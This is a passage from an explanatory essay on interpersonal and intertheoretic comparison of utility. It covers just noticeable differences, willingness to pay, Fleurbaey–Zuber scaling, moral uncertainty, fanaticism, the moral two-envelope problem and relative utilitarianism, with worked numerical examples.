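The threshold δ is called a just noticeable difference, which psychologists usually define as the smallest difference a person detects at least 75% of the time. Doubling the utility function u also doubles δ, so the number of thresholds between two options doesn't depend on the unit.

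In 1881, the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed counting every just noticeable increase in pleasure equally, whoever enjoys it. He treated this as a first principle that nobody could prove. In 1975, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng derived Edgeworth's rule from the principle that society should prefer a change if at least half the people prefer it and the rest are indifferent.

Suppose the utility of two people rises by slightly more than a threshold, while that of two others falls by slightly less. This is an improvement, because only the winners notice. If the losses are slightly more than a threshold and the gains slightly less, the change makes things worse. So if social welfare varies continuously, it must stay the same when two people gain exactly one threshold and the other two lose exactly one.

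The first of two neutral changes raises Ana and Bo by one threshold each and lowers Cleo and Dev by one each. The second raises Ana and Cleo by one and lowers Bo and Dev by one. After both, Ana is two thresholds higher, Dev is two lower, and Bo and Cleo are back where they started. The combined change is also neutral, so Ana's thresholds and Dev's count equally.

Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, reach a similar result without counting people. Each person i has a bundle of goods xᵢ, a continuous utility function uᵢ with no upper or lower limit, and a threshold δᵢ. Society ranks allocations of bundles using its own continuous function u₀ and threshold δ₀. Their main axiom, Consistency, requires that when only one person's bundle changes, society prefers the change if and only if that person does.

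They prove that Consistency holds exactly when u₀ is a continuous, strictly increasing function of people's utilities and also satisfies

u₀(x) = constant + (δ₀/δ₁)u₁(x₁) + … + (δ₀/δₙ)uₙ(xₙ)

on every grid of allocations whose utilities differ, for each person, by a whole number of thresholds.

If Ana's utility rises by exactly δ, she doesn't notice, so u₀ can't rise by more than δ₀. If her utility rises by any more than δ, she prefers the change, so u₀ must rise by more than δ₀. By continuity, a rise of exactly δ in Ana's utility raises u₀ by exactly δ₀. This is true however well off everyone else is, so we can add up the steps to get the sum.

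For example, suppose we can give a spare week of holiday to either Ana or Bo.

| | Gain in utility | Threshold | Noticeable steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Bo | 4 | 1 | 4 |

Giving Bo the week raises u₀ by 4δ₀, and giving it to Ana raises it by 2δ₀. The difference is more than δ₀, so society prefers to give it to Bo. Doubling Bo's numbers would make his gain 8 and his threshold 2, so his gain would still be four steps.

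Argenziano and Gilboa stress that we can find the thresholds from choices alone. But we can't infer from choices that society should ignore every change too small for the affected person to notice. If society only had to agree with people's strict preferences, it could give some people extra weight or use a rule that doesn't add utilities.

Ng also points out that Consistency is plausible only if people care only about their own bundles. If Bo spends his money on cigarettes, his neighbours may suffer even though their bundles stay the same. Ng would hold other people's utilities fixed instead of their bundles, but then consumer choices alone may not provide enough information.

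Ng finds both his majority principle and Consistency compelling. Alexandrie (2023), in *Two impossibility results for social choice under individual indifference intransitivity*, proves that they conflict if society's preferences have a threshold structure like the one above. Suppose Ana gains 1.1 steps and Bo loses 0.9. Only Ana notices, so the majority principle favours the change. But if utilities also add up between grid points, the total rises by only 0.2 steps, too little for society to prefer the change.

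Alexandrie also proves that Consistency conflicts with the principle that society should be indifferent to two people's changes together if it is indifferent to each separately. For example, if Ana and Bo each gain 0.6 steps, neither notices the gain, but the total rises by 1.2 steps and society prefers the change.

### Does finer discrimination mean greater welfare?

Counting noticeable differences gives sensible answers in some cases. Argenziano and Gilboa suggest that a disabled driver notices every extra 100 metres from a parking space, while someone else may not. An extra dollar a day makes a noticeable difference to someone who is starving, but probably not to someone who spends $500 a day.

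But suppose we have one excellent bottle of wine and one ordinary bottle to give to a connoisseur and a novice. The connoisseur can detect many differences between the wines, so the rule gives the connoisseur the better bottle. To Argenziano and Gilboa, this seems unfair because the novice could learn to appreciate good wine and may not have had the money to learn. They show in a two-period model that giving the novice some good wine now can increase the total number of noticeable steps over time.

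This reply doesn't help if the novice will never learn. It also assumes that more steps mean more welfare, which is the point in dispute. The connoisseur may reliably choose the better of two wines while caring very little which one they get.

The tired agent from earlier, who picks the weekend over home less reliably than when rested, makes the problem clearer. If we count noticeable steps, the weekend is only a quarter as far above home when the agent is tired. We would then give tired people less weight because they make more mistakes, even if a weekend away matters more to them. (Noise in people's choices also sets the unit in reward models trained on those choices.)

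The unit also depends on how reliably someone must detect a difference. Suppose we require them to detect it 90% of the time instead of 75%, and this doubles Ana's threshold but quadruples Bo's. Bo's weight relative to Ana's then halves, even though neither person has changed.

### Money as the unit

Cost-benefit analysis avoids these problems by measuring gains and losses by how much people would pay. If Ana would pay £300 to go to the coast and Bo would pay £200 to go to the mountains, the coast comes out £100 ahead. For small gains and losses, this is the same as scaling everyone's utility so that one extra pound adds one unit.

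Measuring welfare this way assumes that an extra pound is worth the same to everyone. Greaves and Lederman find this assumption highly implausible, and point out that economists have relied on it in methods that were supposed to avoid comparing people.

Suppose one person has £1,000,000, another has £10,000, and the natural logarithm of wealth measures the well-being of both on a common scale. The richer person would pay about £10,000 for a benefit that adds 0.01 to their well-being, while the poorer person would pay about £100 for the same gain. Adding up what each would pay therefore gives the richer person's well-being about 100 times as much weight.

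Ng nevertheless recommends counting every dollar equally when we assess particular projects, and using taxes to reduce inequality. Suppose a project costs the poor $5 million and gives the rich $8 million. If the government taxes the rich an extra $7 million and gives the poor an extra $6 million, each group is $1 million better off. Refusing projects because they benefit the rich discourages people from earning money, as taxes do, so Ng thinks it is a less efficient way to help the poor.

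This is a good argument for approving the project along with the transfer. Without the transfer, the poor lose $5 million. Ng accepts that we still need to compare people's utilities to decide how much to redistribute, so money can't replace a common unit of welfare. Gonczarowski and Segev also note that people find it repugnant to value some goods in money.

### Choosing a unit for fairness

If we try to discover a common unit, we can get it wrong, for example by treating Ana's gain and Bo's loss as equal when her gain is twice as large. We could instead choose a unit because it treats people fairly, without claiming that it measures how much things matter to them. Suppose we learned that Bo feels everything twice as intensely as we had thought. We would have to correct a discovered unit, but we could keep a chosen one if we think the intensity of his feelings shouldn't entitle him to more.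 A total in the chosen unit would not be a total of well-being, so we would have to defend it on ethical grounds.

We can find out how small a difference Bo notices or how much he would pay, but we have to decide whether each noticeable difference or each pound should count equally. Some other rules set the unit using only the shape of each person's utility function.

In *Fair Utilitarianism*, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021) choose a unit that gives priority to the poor. They pick a poverty line z and divide each person's vNM utility by its slope at z. An extra pound at the poverty line then adds the same amount to everyone's utility.

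For example, suppose one person's utility is the square root of weekly income and another's is its natural logarithm. With a poverty line of £100, the slopes at different incomes are:

| Weekly income | Square-root person | Logarithm person |
|---|---|---|
| £25 | 2 | 4 |
| £100 | 1 | 1 |
| £400 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Everyone below the line gains more from an extra pound than anyone above it. The person with logarithmic utility, who is more risk averse, has higher priority below the line and lower priority above it.

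Fleurbaey and Zuber prove that this is the only suitable scaling if the population is fixed, nobody likes risk, and both individuals and society maximize expected utility. The result also requires that society prefer a lottery that is better for someone and worse for nobody, and that it never object to moving money from someone above the line to someone below it, provided neither crosses the line. If people's slopes at the line differed, someone just above it could lose more from such a transfer than someone just below it would gain.

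They also derive this scaling in a way that allows some people to like risk. This requires that, when everyone faces the same risk to income, society is no worse off if its members are less risk averse. The poverty line is then the income at which adding a person is neutral when everyone already has that income.

The line matters even for people who are nowhere near poor. Suppose both have £200 a week. With a line of £100, an extra pound is worth 0.71 to the square-root person and 0.5 to the logarithm person. If we raise the line to £400, the extra pound is worth 1.41 to the square-root person and 2 to the logarithm person, so priority switches to the logarithm person.

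The method can also favour a richer person over a poorer one when both are above the line. With a line of £100, an extra pound is worth 0.58 to a person with square-root utility who has £300, but only 0.5 to a person with logarithmic utility who has £200. Fleurbaey and Zuber show that we can't avoid all such cases while respecting people's preferences about risk, unless everyone has the same attitude to risk.

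People with the same income can also have different needs. £100 a week may be enough for one person but not for another who needs a wheelchair. Fleurbaey and Zuber suggest that "income" could stand for a broader measure of well-being that we can already compare between people. That would take needs into account, but we would have to find such a measure before using their method.

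## Can the strength of reasons be compared across moral theories?

The problem of adding up Ana's and Bo's utilities also arises for one person who is unsure which moral theory is true. In an example from *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020), Sophie can order factory-farmed chicken or a vegetable dish, but she isn't sure whether animals have rights. Suppose she has 60% credence (degree of belief) in a theory on which the chicken is slightly better, and 40% credence in a theory on which ordering the chicken is seriously wrong. It seems sensible for her to order the vegetables, even though she thinks the chicken is probably the better choice.

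The choice-worthiness of an option, according to a moral theory, is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. Several philosophers, including Ted Lockhart, Jacob Ross and Andrew Sepielli, have proposed maximizing expected choice-worthiness. To calculate it, we multiply an option's choice-worthiness on each theory by our credence in that theory, then add up the results. If the chicken is better by 1 on Sophie's first theory and worse by 10 on her second, its expected advantage is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4, so she should order the vegetables.

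To compare two options x and y, we only need differences in choice-worthiness. If pᵢ is our credence in theory i and CWᵢ is its choice-worthiness function, the expected advantage of x over y is

p₁(CW₁(x) − CW₁(y)) + p₂(CW₂(x) − CW₂(y)) + …

As with Ana's and Bo's utilities, the zeros cancel, so the theories don't need a common zero. But the units don't cancel, so Sophie has to know how a difference on one theory compares with a difference on the other.

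The zeros cancel only if our credence in each theory is the same whichever option we are evaluating, as *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* assumes. *Accounting for Context* (2026) studies methods that adjust credences to the context of a decision, and shows that some of them can favour an option every theory ranks lower. For example, suppose x and y are worth 10 and 11 on one theory and 1 and 2 on another. If we use only the first theory to evaluate x and only the second to evaluate y, x scores 10 and y scores 2. Adding 20 to the second theory's numbers would put y ahead, so the ranking now depends on utility levels as well as differences.

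### Average and total utilitarianism

Total utilitarianism ranks populations by total well-being, and average utilitarianism by average well-being. In *Does MITE Make Right?*, Hedden considers a policy that would increase the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion but halve average well-being. If average well-being is now 1, the policy raises total well-being from 6 billion to 12 billion and lowers the average from 1 to 0.5.

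To weigh this gain against this loss, we need a common unit. In a world with one person, total and average well-being are the same number, so we could give that person's well-being the same value on both theories. The policy then gains 6 billion on the total view and loses 0.5 on the average view. We should adopt it unless we are about 12 billion times as confident in the average view as in the total view.

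We could instead match the theories at a larger population of N people, so that giving each of them one more unit of well-being is worth the same on both theories. This multiplies the average view's numbers by N.

| Population at which we match the theories | Gain on the total view | Loss on the average view | Credence in the average view needed to reject the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 billion | 0.5 | 99.9999999917% |
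| 6 billion | 6 billion | 3 billion | 66.7% |
| 10²⁰ | 6 billion | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 0.000000012% |

Matching at one person makes the total view dominate almost any real decision about population, and matching at 10²⁰ people makes the average view dominate. Neither theory gives today's population a special role, though matching there, as in the middle row, looks more reasonable. Someone who matched the theories at the current population in 1800 would have arrived at a different unit.

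Hedden notes that, for a given fall in the average, the total view outweighs the average view when the population grows enough, whichever unit we choose. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, prove similar results for several rivals of the total view. Suppose we add one person with a life worth living, but below the average, to a population of n people. The total view's gain is the same for every n, while the average view's loss shrinks towards zero as n grows. So if we have any credence in the total view, and divide the rest among the rivals they consider, adding the person has higher expected value once n is large enough, and the unit affects only how large n has to be.

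### The case against comparison

James Hudson, Edward Gracely, Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman have argued that we can never compare choice-worthiness across theories, and Broome thinks we almost never can. Their most general argument is that a theory's ranking of lotteries leaves the unit of choice-worthiness arbitrary, just as a person's preferences leave the unit of utility arbitrary. We can multiply one theory's numbers by a million without changing what the theory implies about any choice.

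Hedden adds that we have more evidence when we compare people than when we compare moral theories, which have no bodies or brains. If two patients undergo the same painful procedure, protest equally loudly and have similar brain activity, they are probably suffering to a similar degree.

But the argument from arbitrary units rules out comparisons only if a moral theory is nothing more than its ranking of options, and *Moral Uncertainty* gives examples that suggest otherwise. Two utilitarians might agree about human welfare, while only one thinks animals matter. It is natural to say that saving a human life is equally important on both views, and that there is additional value in the world on the view that includes animals. We also understand the claim that someone used to think stealing from big corporations was mildly wrong and now thinks it is outrageous.

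A sceptic could reply that Laura has only moved stealing down her ranking of actions, perhaps from the 40th percentile to the 20th. This would explain how we talk about Laura, but not why Sophie should order the vegetables. Sophie's reason is that the possible wrong is much bigger than the possible benefit, and percentiles don't measure how big either one is.

Sceptics also object that comparisons let one theory dominate another, as in the top row of the table. *Moral Uncertainty* answers with an empirical case. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Until physicists had done the calculations, this hypothesis would have dominated any estimate of the test's expected value, but that was no reason to think the end of the world would be less bad. Similarly, if more is at stake on one moral theory, we should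 expect that theory to have more influence. This is a good reply to people who reject a comparison just because one theory dominates, but it doesn't help us choose between the rows of the table.

### Comparisons from shared verdicts

Ross and Sepielli suggested finding something two theories agree about and using it as the unit. In Sepielli's version, we find three options that both theories rank in the same order, with the same ratio of differences between them. We then give each option the same value on both theories.

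Average and total utilitarianism agree about the ratio of differences between worlds with one person at level 10, 4 or 2. On both theories, the step from 4 to 10 is three times the step from 2 to 4, so the proposal assigns both the values 10, 4 and 2. But the theories also agree that the ratio is 3 when each world has two people at these levels. The total view now assigns 20, 8 and 4, while the average view still assigns 10, 4 and 2. Hedden points out that we can't make the theories' values match in both cases, and Sepielli has abandoned the proposal. Theories can agree about a ratio without agreeing about the size of the differences, because a ratio has no unit.

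Some theories have more in common than ratios. Greaves and Ord compare the total view with a theory on which only the well-being of people who already exist matters. It seems natural to match these theories on the value of helping existing people. Suppose everyone alive could give up 0.1% of their lifetime well-being to reduce the risk of imminent human extinction by 1 in 100,000. If there would otherwise be 7 billion people per century for a million years, existing people would lose the equivalent of 7 million lives, and the sacrifice would save 700 million lives in expectation. The net gain on the total view is 99 times the loss on the other theory, so the sacrifice is worth making if our credence in the total view is more than about 1% of our credence in the other theory.

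Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, proposes comparing theories only within classes that share sufficiently strong principles. One version of this idea matches theories on the kinds of reason they share, such as reasons to promote pleasure. *Moral Uncertainty* raises a difficulty with three theories:

- On the first, a unit of pleasure is worth as much as a unit of knowledge.
- On the second, a unit of knowledge is worth as much as a unit of beauty.
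- On the third, a unit of beauty is worth as much as two units of pleasure.

Suppose pleasure is worth 1 on the first theory. Then knowledge is worth 1 on the first two theories, beauty is worth 1 on the last two, and pleasure is worth 1/2 on the third. But matching the first and third theories on pleasure makes it worth 1 on both. Tarsney avoids the contradiction by requiring anyone who holds these credences to have a belief that explains why the value of pleasure varies. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord object that this assumes people already have beliefs about how theories compare, which is what the sceptic questions.

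Ross also suggested comparing theories using our verdicts about what to do when we are uncertain which theory is true. On this approach, "eating veal matters 100 times as much on the philosopher Peter Singer's theory as on traditional morality" means, among other things, that it is rational to avoid veal if we have more than about 1% credence in Singer's theory and otherwise accept traditional morality. Stefan Riedener has proved that if these verdicts and each moral theory satisfy certain decision-theoretic axioms, we can choose units for the theories so that the verdicts maximize expected choice-worthiness.

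Hedden compares this with Harsanyi's theorem, which shows that weights exist but requires a ranking of social outcomes before we can find them. *Moral Uncertainty* objects that this explains things backwards, since we think Sophie should avoid chicken because of how much might be at stake. Even so, firm verdicts in a few cases would give us units to use in others. Hedden reports having almost no such verdicts, except where one theory is nearly certain.

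### A scale common to all theories

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue that choice-worthiness is a real quantity, like mass, and that all moral theories ascribe amounts of the same quantity. If everything in the universe had twice as much mass, the ratios between masses would be the same, but the universe would arguably be different. Similarly, two moral theories could rank all lotteries the same way even though every difference in choice-worthiness is twice as large on one as on the other. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord call the theory with the larger differences an amplified version of the other.

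Suppose Sophie used to think that a friend's welfare mattered ten times as much as a stranger's, because friendship gives it extra value. She now thinks everyone's welfare matters equally. She may have decided that friendship adds no value, which lowers the value of her friends' welfare from 10 to 1. Or she may have decided that she stands in a morally similar relationship to everyone, which raises the value of strangers' welfare from 1 to 10. Both views are utilitarian and recommend the same actions, but disappointment would be a fitting response to the first and a new sense of connection to the second. Helping people is also ten times as important on the second view as on the first, relative to what matters on the other moral theories she still takes seriously.

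On this account, "utilitarianism" names a family of theories with different levels of amplification. We divide our credence among the versions of average utilitarianism and the versions of total utilitarianism, instead of asking for the right exchange rate between the two.

The example gives good reason to think that amplified theories are possible, since the two views give different reasons for the same actions. But the 1 and the 10 come from Sophie's old theory. The common scale explains what a comparison between average and total utilitarianism would mean, but without a third theory to connect them, it is hard to see what evidence could favour one version of the average view over another with a million times as much at stake. *Moral Uncertainty* recommends relying on intuitions about cases and on theoretical arguments, as in the rest of ethics.

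### Fanaticism

If much more is at stake on some theories than on others, a theory we think is almost certainly false can determine what we should do. Suppose Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. According to utilitarianism, saving the lives has a value of 10 and the lie has a value of −0.01, so lying is better by 9.99. Doug is almost certain that utilitarianism is true, but he has a credence of one in a billion in a near-absolutist theory on which a lie is as bad as a trillion deaths. If a life has the same value on both theories, this credence makes lying as bad in expectation as 10⁻⁹ × 10¹² = 1,000 deaths, so Doug should let the ten people die.

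*Moral Uncertainty* gives the original version of the case, in which the other theory is fully absolutist and lying is infinitely bad. Any positive credence in that theory then outweighs the ten lives. But Doug should also have some credence in a theory on which letting people die is infinitely bad, so the calculation can't rank his options.

Ross considered either accepting the fanatical conclusion or having at most an infinitesimal credence in such theories. The second option seems overconfident. If thoughtful people all came to accept absolutism after long reflection, Doug ought to take it more seriously, but he couldn't if he had started with a credence of zero. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord mainly reply that fanaticism isn't specific to moral uncertainty, since a small chance that churchgoing leads to an infinitely good heaven causes the same problem. They are right, but this doesn't give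 Doug a reason to save the ten people.

They also point out that Doug could match the theories on the badness of lying instead of the value of a life. On utilitarianism, saving ten lives by lying is worth 9.99/0.01 = 999 times as much as avoiding the lie. If the lie is equally bad on both theories, far more is at stake on utilitarianism. Even if Doug thinks this matching is probably wrong, he needs only about a thousandth as much credence in this amplified utilitarianism as in the near-absolutist theory for lying to have the higher expected value.

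This gives the right answer, but it does so by letting another unlikely, high-stakes theory decide. Greaves and Ord recommend having very low credence in "hysterical" versions of a theory, on which everything matters a million times more than it does on the natural version. The credences have to fall quickly enough, though. If Doug gives the natural version a credence of 1/2 and halves his credence each time the stakes go up tenfold, the expected stakes are

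1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 10 + 1/8 × 100 + …

Each term is five times the one before, so the sum is infinite.

### The two-envelope problem

Suppose a chicken's welfare counts either 0.01 times or 1 times as much as a human's, with even odds. The chicken's expected weight in human units is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.505. A human's expected weight in chicken units is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 1 = 50.5, not the 1/0.505 ≈ 1.98 we might infer from the first calculation.

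The choice of unit affects whom we should help. If we can give the same benefit to either one human or each of ten chickens, then in human units helping the chickens is worth 5.05 and helping the human is worth 1. In chicken units, helping the chickens is worth 10 and helping the human is worth 50.5.

A similar puzzle about money gives the problem its name. One of two envelopes contains twice as much as the other, and you pick one at random. If it contains X, the other seems equally likely to contain 2X or X/2, for an average of 1.25X, so you should switch. But by the same argument, you should then switch back. Hoffmann (2022), in *Rationality applied*, counts at least 150 papers on this puzzle. With money, we can find the mistake by measuring the amounts in pounds. If the envelopes contain £10 and £20, switching is as likely to gain you £10 as to lose you £10. X stood for £10 in one case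 and £20 in the other, so we shouldn't have treated it as a fixed amount.

The moral version has no equivalent of pounds. As *the moral two envelopes problem and the moral weights* explains, the writer Brian Tomasik considers the money version solvable and the moral version unsolvable. The two calculations for the chicken put the moral theories on different scales:

| | Human, in human units | Chicken, in human units | Human, in chicken units | Chicken, in chicken units |
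|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-weight theory | 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 1 |
| Equal-weight theory | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected value | 1 | 0.505 | 50.5 | 1 |

Changing from human to chicken units multiplies the low-weight theory's numbers by 100 and leaves the equal-weight theory's numbers alone, whereas converting pounds to pence would multiply both rows by the same number. Using human units assumes that a human's welfare is equally valuable on both theories, and using chicken units assumes the same about a chicken's welfare. The arithmetic is correct in both calculations, but if the theories are incomparable, neither calculation is right.

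*Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* argues for measuring moral weight in human units. We know how bad pain is from our own experience, and we don't revise that judgment when we learn how the brain works. Finding out that humans have 86 billion neurons instead of 100 billion doesn't make a headache any less bad. We are unsure how much of the same thing chickens have, which is an empirical question. Chicken units also fail if chickens might not be conscious, because if they aren't, a human is worth infinitely many chickens. One objection is that a rational chicken could argue the same way for chicken units. The post accepts that different moral agents might therefore disagree, but considers this no worse than other moral disagreements.

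This is convincing when we are unsure what chickens feel, but less so when we are unsure what matters. *Moral Uncertainty* describes Thomas, who thinks human welfare is more valuable than animal welfare because humans are rational as well as sentient, and then comes to think the two are equally valuable. If he now thinks animals are rational in the way that matters, animal welfare is more valuable than he thought. If he now thinks rationality adds nothing, human welfare is less valuable than he thought, and the value of a chicken's welfare stays the same.

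With a common scale, we can average over different possibilities. Suppose a human and a chicken are worth 1 and 0.01 with probability 1/2, 1 and 1 with probability 1/4, and 0.01 and 0.01 with probability 1/4. The expected values are 0.7525 for the human and 0.2575 for the chicken, so a chicken counts about 0.34 times as much as a human. We get the same ratio in any unit, provided we convert all three possibilities at the same rate.

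### Deciding without comparisons

If we can't compare the strength of reasons across theories, we could simply follow the theory we find most credible, a rule known as My Favourite Theory. Hedden objects that this ignores the stakes. Under this rule, someone who is 51% confident that an act is slightly better than the alternative, and 49% confident that it is monstrous, would do it. The rule also depends on how we count theories, as Greaves and Ord point out. With 40% credence in utilitarianism and 60% in Kantian ethics, we would follow Kantian ethics. But if we count three versions of Kantian ethics separately, at 20% each, we would follow utilitarianism.

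Gustafsson defended this rule with Torpman, but later argued in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that it can also recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite choices according to every theory we have any credence in. For example, suppose we have 51% credence in one theory and 49% in another. Following the rule, we accept an offer that is better by 1 on the first theory and worse by 2 on the second. Our credences then swap, and we accept a second offer that is worse by 2 on the first theory and better by 1 on the second. On both theories, accepting both offers is worse than refusing both.

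We could also let theories vote, weighting each theory's votes by our credence in it. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord recommend the Borda count for theories that only rank options.

| Credence | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 30% | A, B, C |
| 30% | B, C, A |
| 40% | C, A, B |

The weighted Borda scores are 1.0 for A, 0.9 for B and 1.1 for C, so Jason should hire C. If A withdraws, B beats C by 60% to 40%. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord accept that the choice can depend on which options are available. They also note that the usual complaint about the Borda count, that voters can gain by misreporting their preferences, doesn't apply, because moral theories can't misreport their rankings. For theories with interval scales, they recommend giving every theory's choice-worthiness the same variance, while Lockhart proposed giving every theory the same range. Gustafsson argues that the Borda count and variance normalization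 can also recommend series of choices that are wrong according to every theory.

A third approach is a moral parliament, in which each theory gets delegates in proportion to our credence in it and the delegates negotiate over what to do. *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* suggests this for cases where human welfare provides several possible units, such as pleasures and satisfied preferences, and we don't know how the units compare.

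The Nash product can model such negotiations without a common unit if we raise each theory's gain to the power of our credence in that theory. Suppose we have £100 to divide between two charities. We have 70% credence in a theory on which only the money we give to the first matters, and 30% in a theory on which only the money we give to the second matters. If failing to agree means giving nothing, we maximize s^0.7 × (100 − s)^0.3, where s is the first charity's share in pounds, so we give £70 to the first charity and £30 to the second. But if failing to agree means following the more credible theory, the first charity already gets all £100, and any compromise is a loss by that theory's standards. We have to choose the disagreement point ourselves, because there is no actual negotiation whose failure would show us what it is.

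## What happens if everyone's best and worst options are scored one and zero?

Range normalization sets each person's scale by giving their worst option a utility of 0 and their best option a utility of 1. If uᵢ is any vNM utility function for person i, the normalized utility of an option x is

nᵢ(x) = (uᵢ(x) − min uᵢ) / (max uᵢ − min uᵢ),

where the minimum and maximum are taken over some set of options. Someone who is indifferent between all the options gets 0 for each of them. Relative utilitarianism ranks options by the sum of everyone's normalized utilities, n₁(x) + n₂(x) + …

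nᵢ(x) is a ratio of utility differences, so it is the same whichever scale we start from. If nᵢ(x) is 0.6, x is exactly as good for person i as a 60% chance of their best option and a 40% chance of their worst.

In the holiday example, Ana's utilities for the coast, the mountains and staying home were 10, 0 and −5, and Bo's were 0, 6 and −2. Normalizing over all three options gives:

| | Ana | Bo | Total |
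|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Mountains | 0.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Home | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mountains have the higher total. But if we leave out staying home, each destination is one person's best option and the other's worst, so both totals are 1. With only two people and two options, every disagreement is a tie under relative utilitarianism.

### The axiomatic case

In Harsanyi's theorem, the overall ranking maximizes a weighted sum of people's utilities, but the theorem does not determine the weights. Several economists have added axioms that make the weights equal once the utilities are range-normalized.

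*Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) weakens Arrow's conditions, chiefly by letting the social ranking depend on how strong people's preferences are. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) gives an example of why one might want this. Two people have utilities of 1 and 0 for option f, 0 and 1 for option g, and α each for option h. Arrow's independence condition requires the same social ranking for every α between 0 and 1, yet h seems the worst option when α is 0.01 and the best when α is 0.99. Relative utilitarianism gives h a total of 2α and the other two options a total of 1 each, so h ranks first when α is above 0.5.

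Dhillon and Mertens replace Arrow's condition with one about redundant options. An option is redundant if a single lottery over the other options is exactly as good for everyone. When α is 0.5, h is redundant, because both people regard it as equal to a coin toss between f and g. The new condition says that preferences about redundant options must not affect how society ranks the rest. (Brandl extends the result to people who disagree about probabilities as well as outcomes. Society then averages their probabilities and adds up their normalized utilities.)

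Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, give a simpler derivation. They imagine watching the choices of a planner who satisfies the vNM axioms and always prefers an option that is better for someone and worse for nobody. Suppose we move a small amount of probability from Ana's worst option to her best, without affecting anyone else. How much probability must we move from Bo's best option to his worst to leave the planner indifferent? The answer is the planner's exchange rate between Ana and Bo. Three axioms make it equal to 1:

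- Separability. The rate depends only on Ana's and Bo's preferences, so the planner can't give Ana extra weight for being in a minority.
- Invariance. The rate stays the same if people change their minds only about redundant options. With enough options, this stops the planner from giving Ana less weight for having bad taste.
- Anonymity. The planner treats everyone symmetrically.

Their proof requires at least three people and more than six times as many options as people. They defend the second requirement by noting that there are probably more possible income tax codes than US citizens.

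In 1998, Edi Karni instead assumed that people are equally well off if each has the same chance of getting their best option and otherwise gets their worst. Karni and Weymark use a related idea in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* (2024). They measure how strongly someone prefers one lottery to another by the difference in normalized utility. If Ana prefers p to q exactly as strongly as Bo prefers q to p, and everyone else is indifferent, their impartiality axiom implies that p and q are equally good overall. Let s be the strength of each preference and w the weights from Harsanyi's theorem. Then w(Ana) × s = w(Bo) × s, so the weights are equal.

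Uzi Segal's 2000 version, *Let's Agree That All Dictatorships Are Equally Bad*, is about dividing a bundle of goods, some or all of which may go to nobody. The intuition behind the title is that if everyone wants as much as possible for themselves, giving everything to one person scores 1 for that person and 0 for everyone else, whoever that person is.

None of these theorems shows that getting their best option instead of their worst matters as much to Ana as to Bo. Karni and Weymark acknowledge this. They treat people as having equal capacities for well-being, whether or not people do, and follow Robbins in calling this an ethical postulate. Börgers and Choo offer their axioms as a description of how a planner might choose and take no position on how a planner should choose.

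### Which options set the scale?

Each person's best and worst options depend on which options we include. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, show that there are two natural ways to choose which options to include, and each comes from weakening a different part of Arrow's theorem.

Peitler and Schlag distinguish the menu of currently available options from the set of all possible options. They read Arrow's independence condition as saying that the ranking of options on the menu can't depend on preferences about options outside it. But Arrow also assumed, without stating it, that removing an option from the menu never changes the ranking of the others, an assumption they call menu independence. They prove that no rule satisfies both conditions if it must also obey the vNM axioms, treat people symmetrically, and rank one lottery above another whenever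 the first is better for someone and worse for nobody.

To weaken these conditions, they introduce comparable options. An option is comparable to a set of other options if, for each person, some lottery over that set is exactly as good. Nobody then ranks the option above their best option in the set or below their worst. The lottery can differ from person to person, so an option can be comparable without being redundant. In Brandl's example, h is comparable to f and g whatever α is, but it is redundant only when α is 0.5.

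Suppose there are n people and at least 2n + 4 possible options. Peitler and Schlag's two theorems are:

- Suppose we keep Arrow's independence condition but require menu independence only when the removed options are comparable to those that remain. Then the only rule that satisfies all the conditions is the sum of utilities normalized over the menu.
- Suppose we keep menu independence but let the ranking depend on preferences about options outside the menu, unless those options are comparable to the rest. Then the only rule is the sum of utilities normalized over all possible options.

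Harsanyi's theorem already gives a weighted sum, and the proof of the menu theorem uses symmetry to show that the weights are equal. The proof adds one special option for each person, which is as good for that person as their best option on the menu and as bad for everyone else as their worst. These options are comparable to the menu, so adding them doesn't change the ranking of the original options. By symmetry, the planner must be indifferent between Ana's special option and Bo's. The weighted sum is Ana's weight for Ana's option and Bo's weight for Bo's, so the two weights are equal.

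With fewer than 2n + 1 possible options, other rules satisfy the same conditions.

### How an extra option changes the winner

Suppose Ella and Finn prefer x to y, and Gus prefers y to x. If these are the only options, x wins 2 to 1. Now we add an option z, which Ella and Finn think is terrible and Gus ranks halfway between x and y.

| | Ella | Finn | Gus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
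| y | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 2.8 |
| z | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Now y wins by 2.8 to 2, although nobody's preferences have changed and everyone prefers y to z. Ella's and Finn's worst option used to be y, but with z available, the step from x to y is only a tenth of their range. The weakened form of menu independence allows this change because z is worse than both x and y for Ella and Finn, so it isn't comparable to either option. The total for y exceeds the total for x whenever Ella's and Finn's step from y to z is bigger than their step from x to y.

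Gonczarowski and Segev report that Arrow called adding up normalized utilities "extremely unsatisfactory" because the sums are sensitive to options that nobody would choose.

One could reply that we learn something important from z, namely that Ella and Finn don't care much about the difference between x and y. Peitler and Schlag make this kind of argument with Pearce's kindergarten example, where four children would get one extra toy under x and a fifth would die. If we score only x and y, x wins 4 to 1. But we can also include imagined options in which one of the four dies instead. If each of the four then scores y at 0.999, y wins 4.996 to 4.

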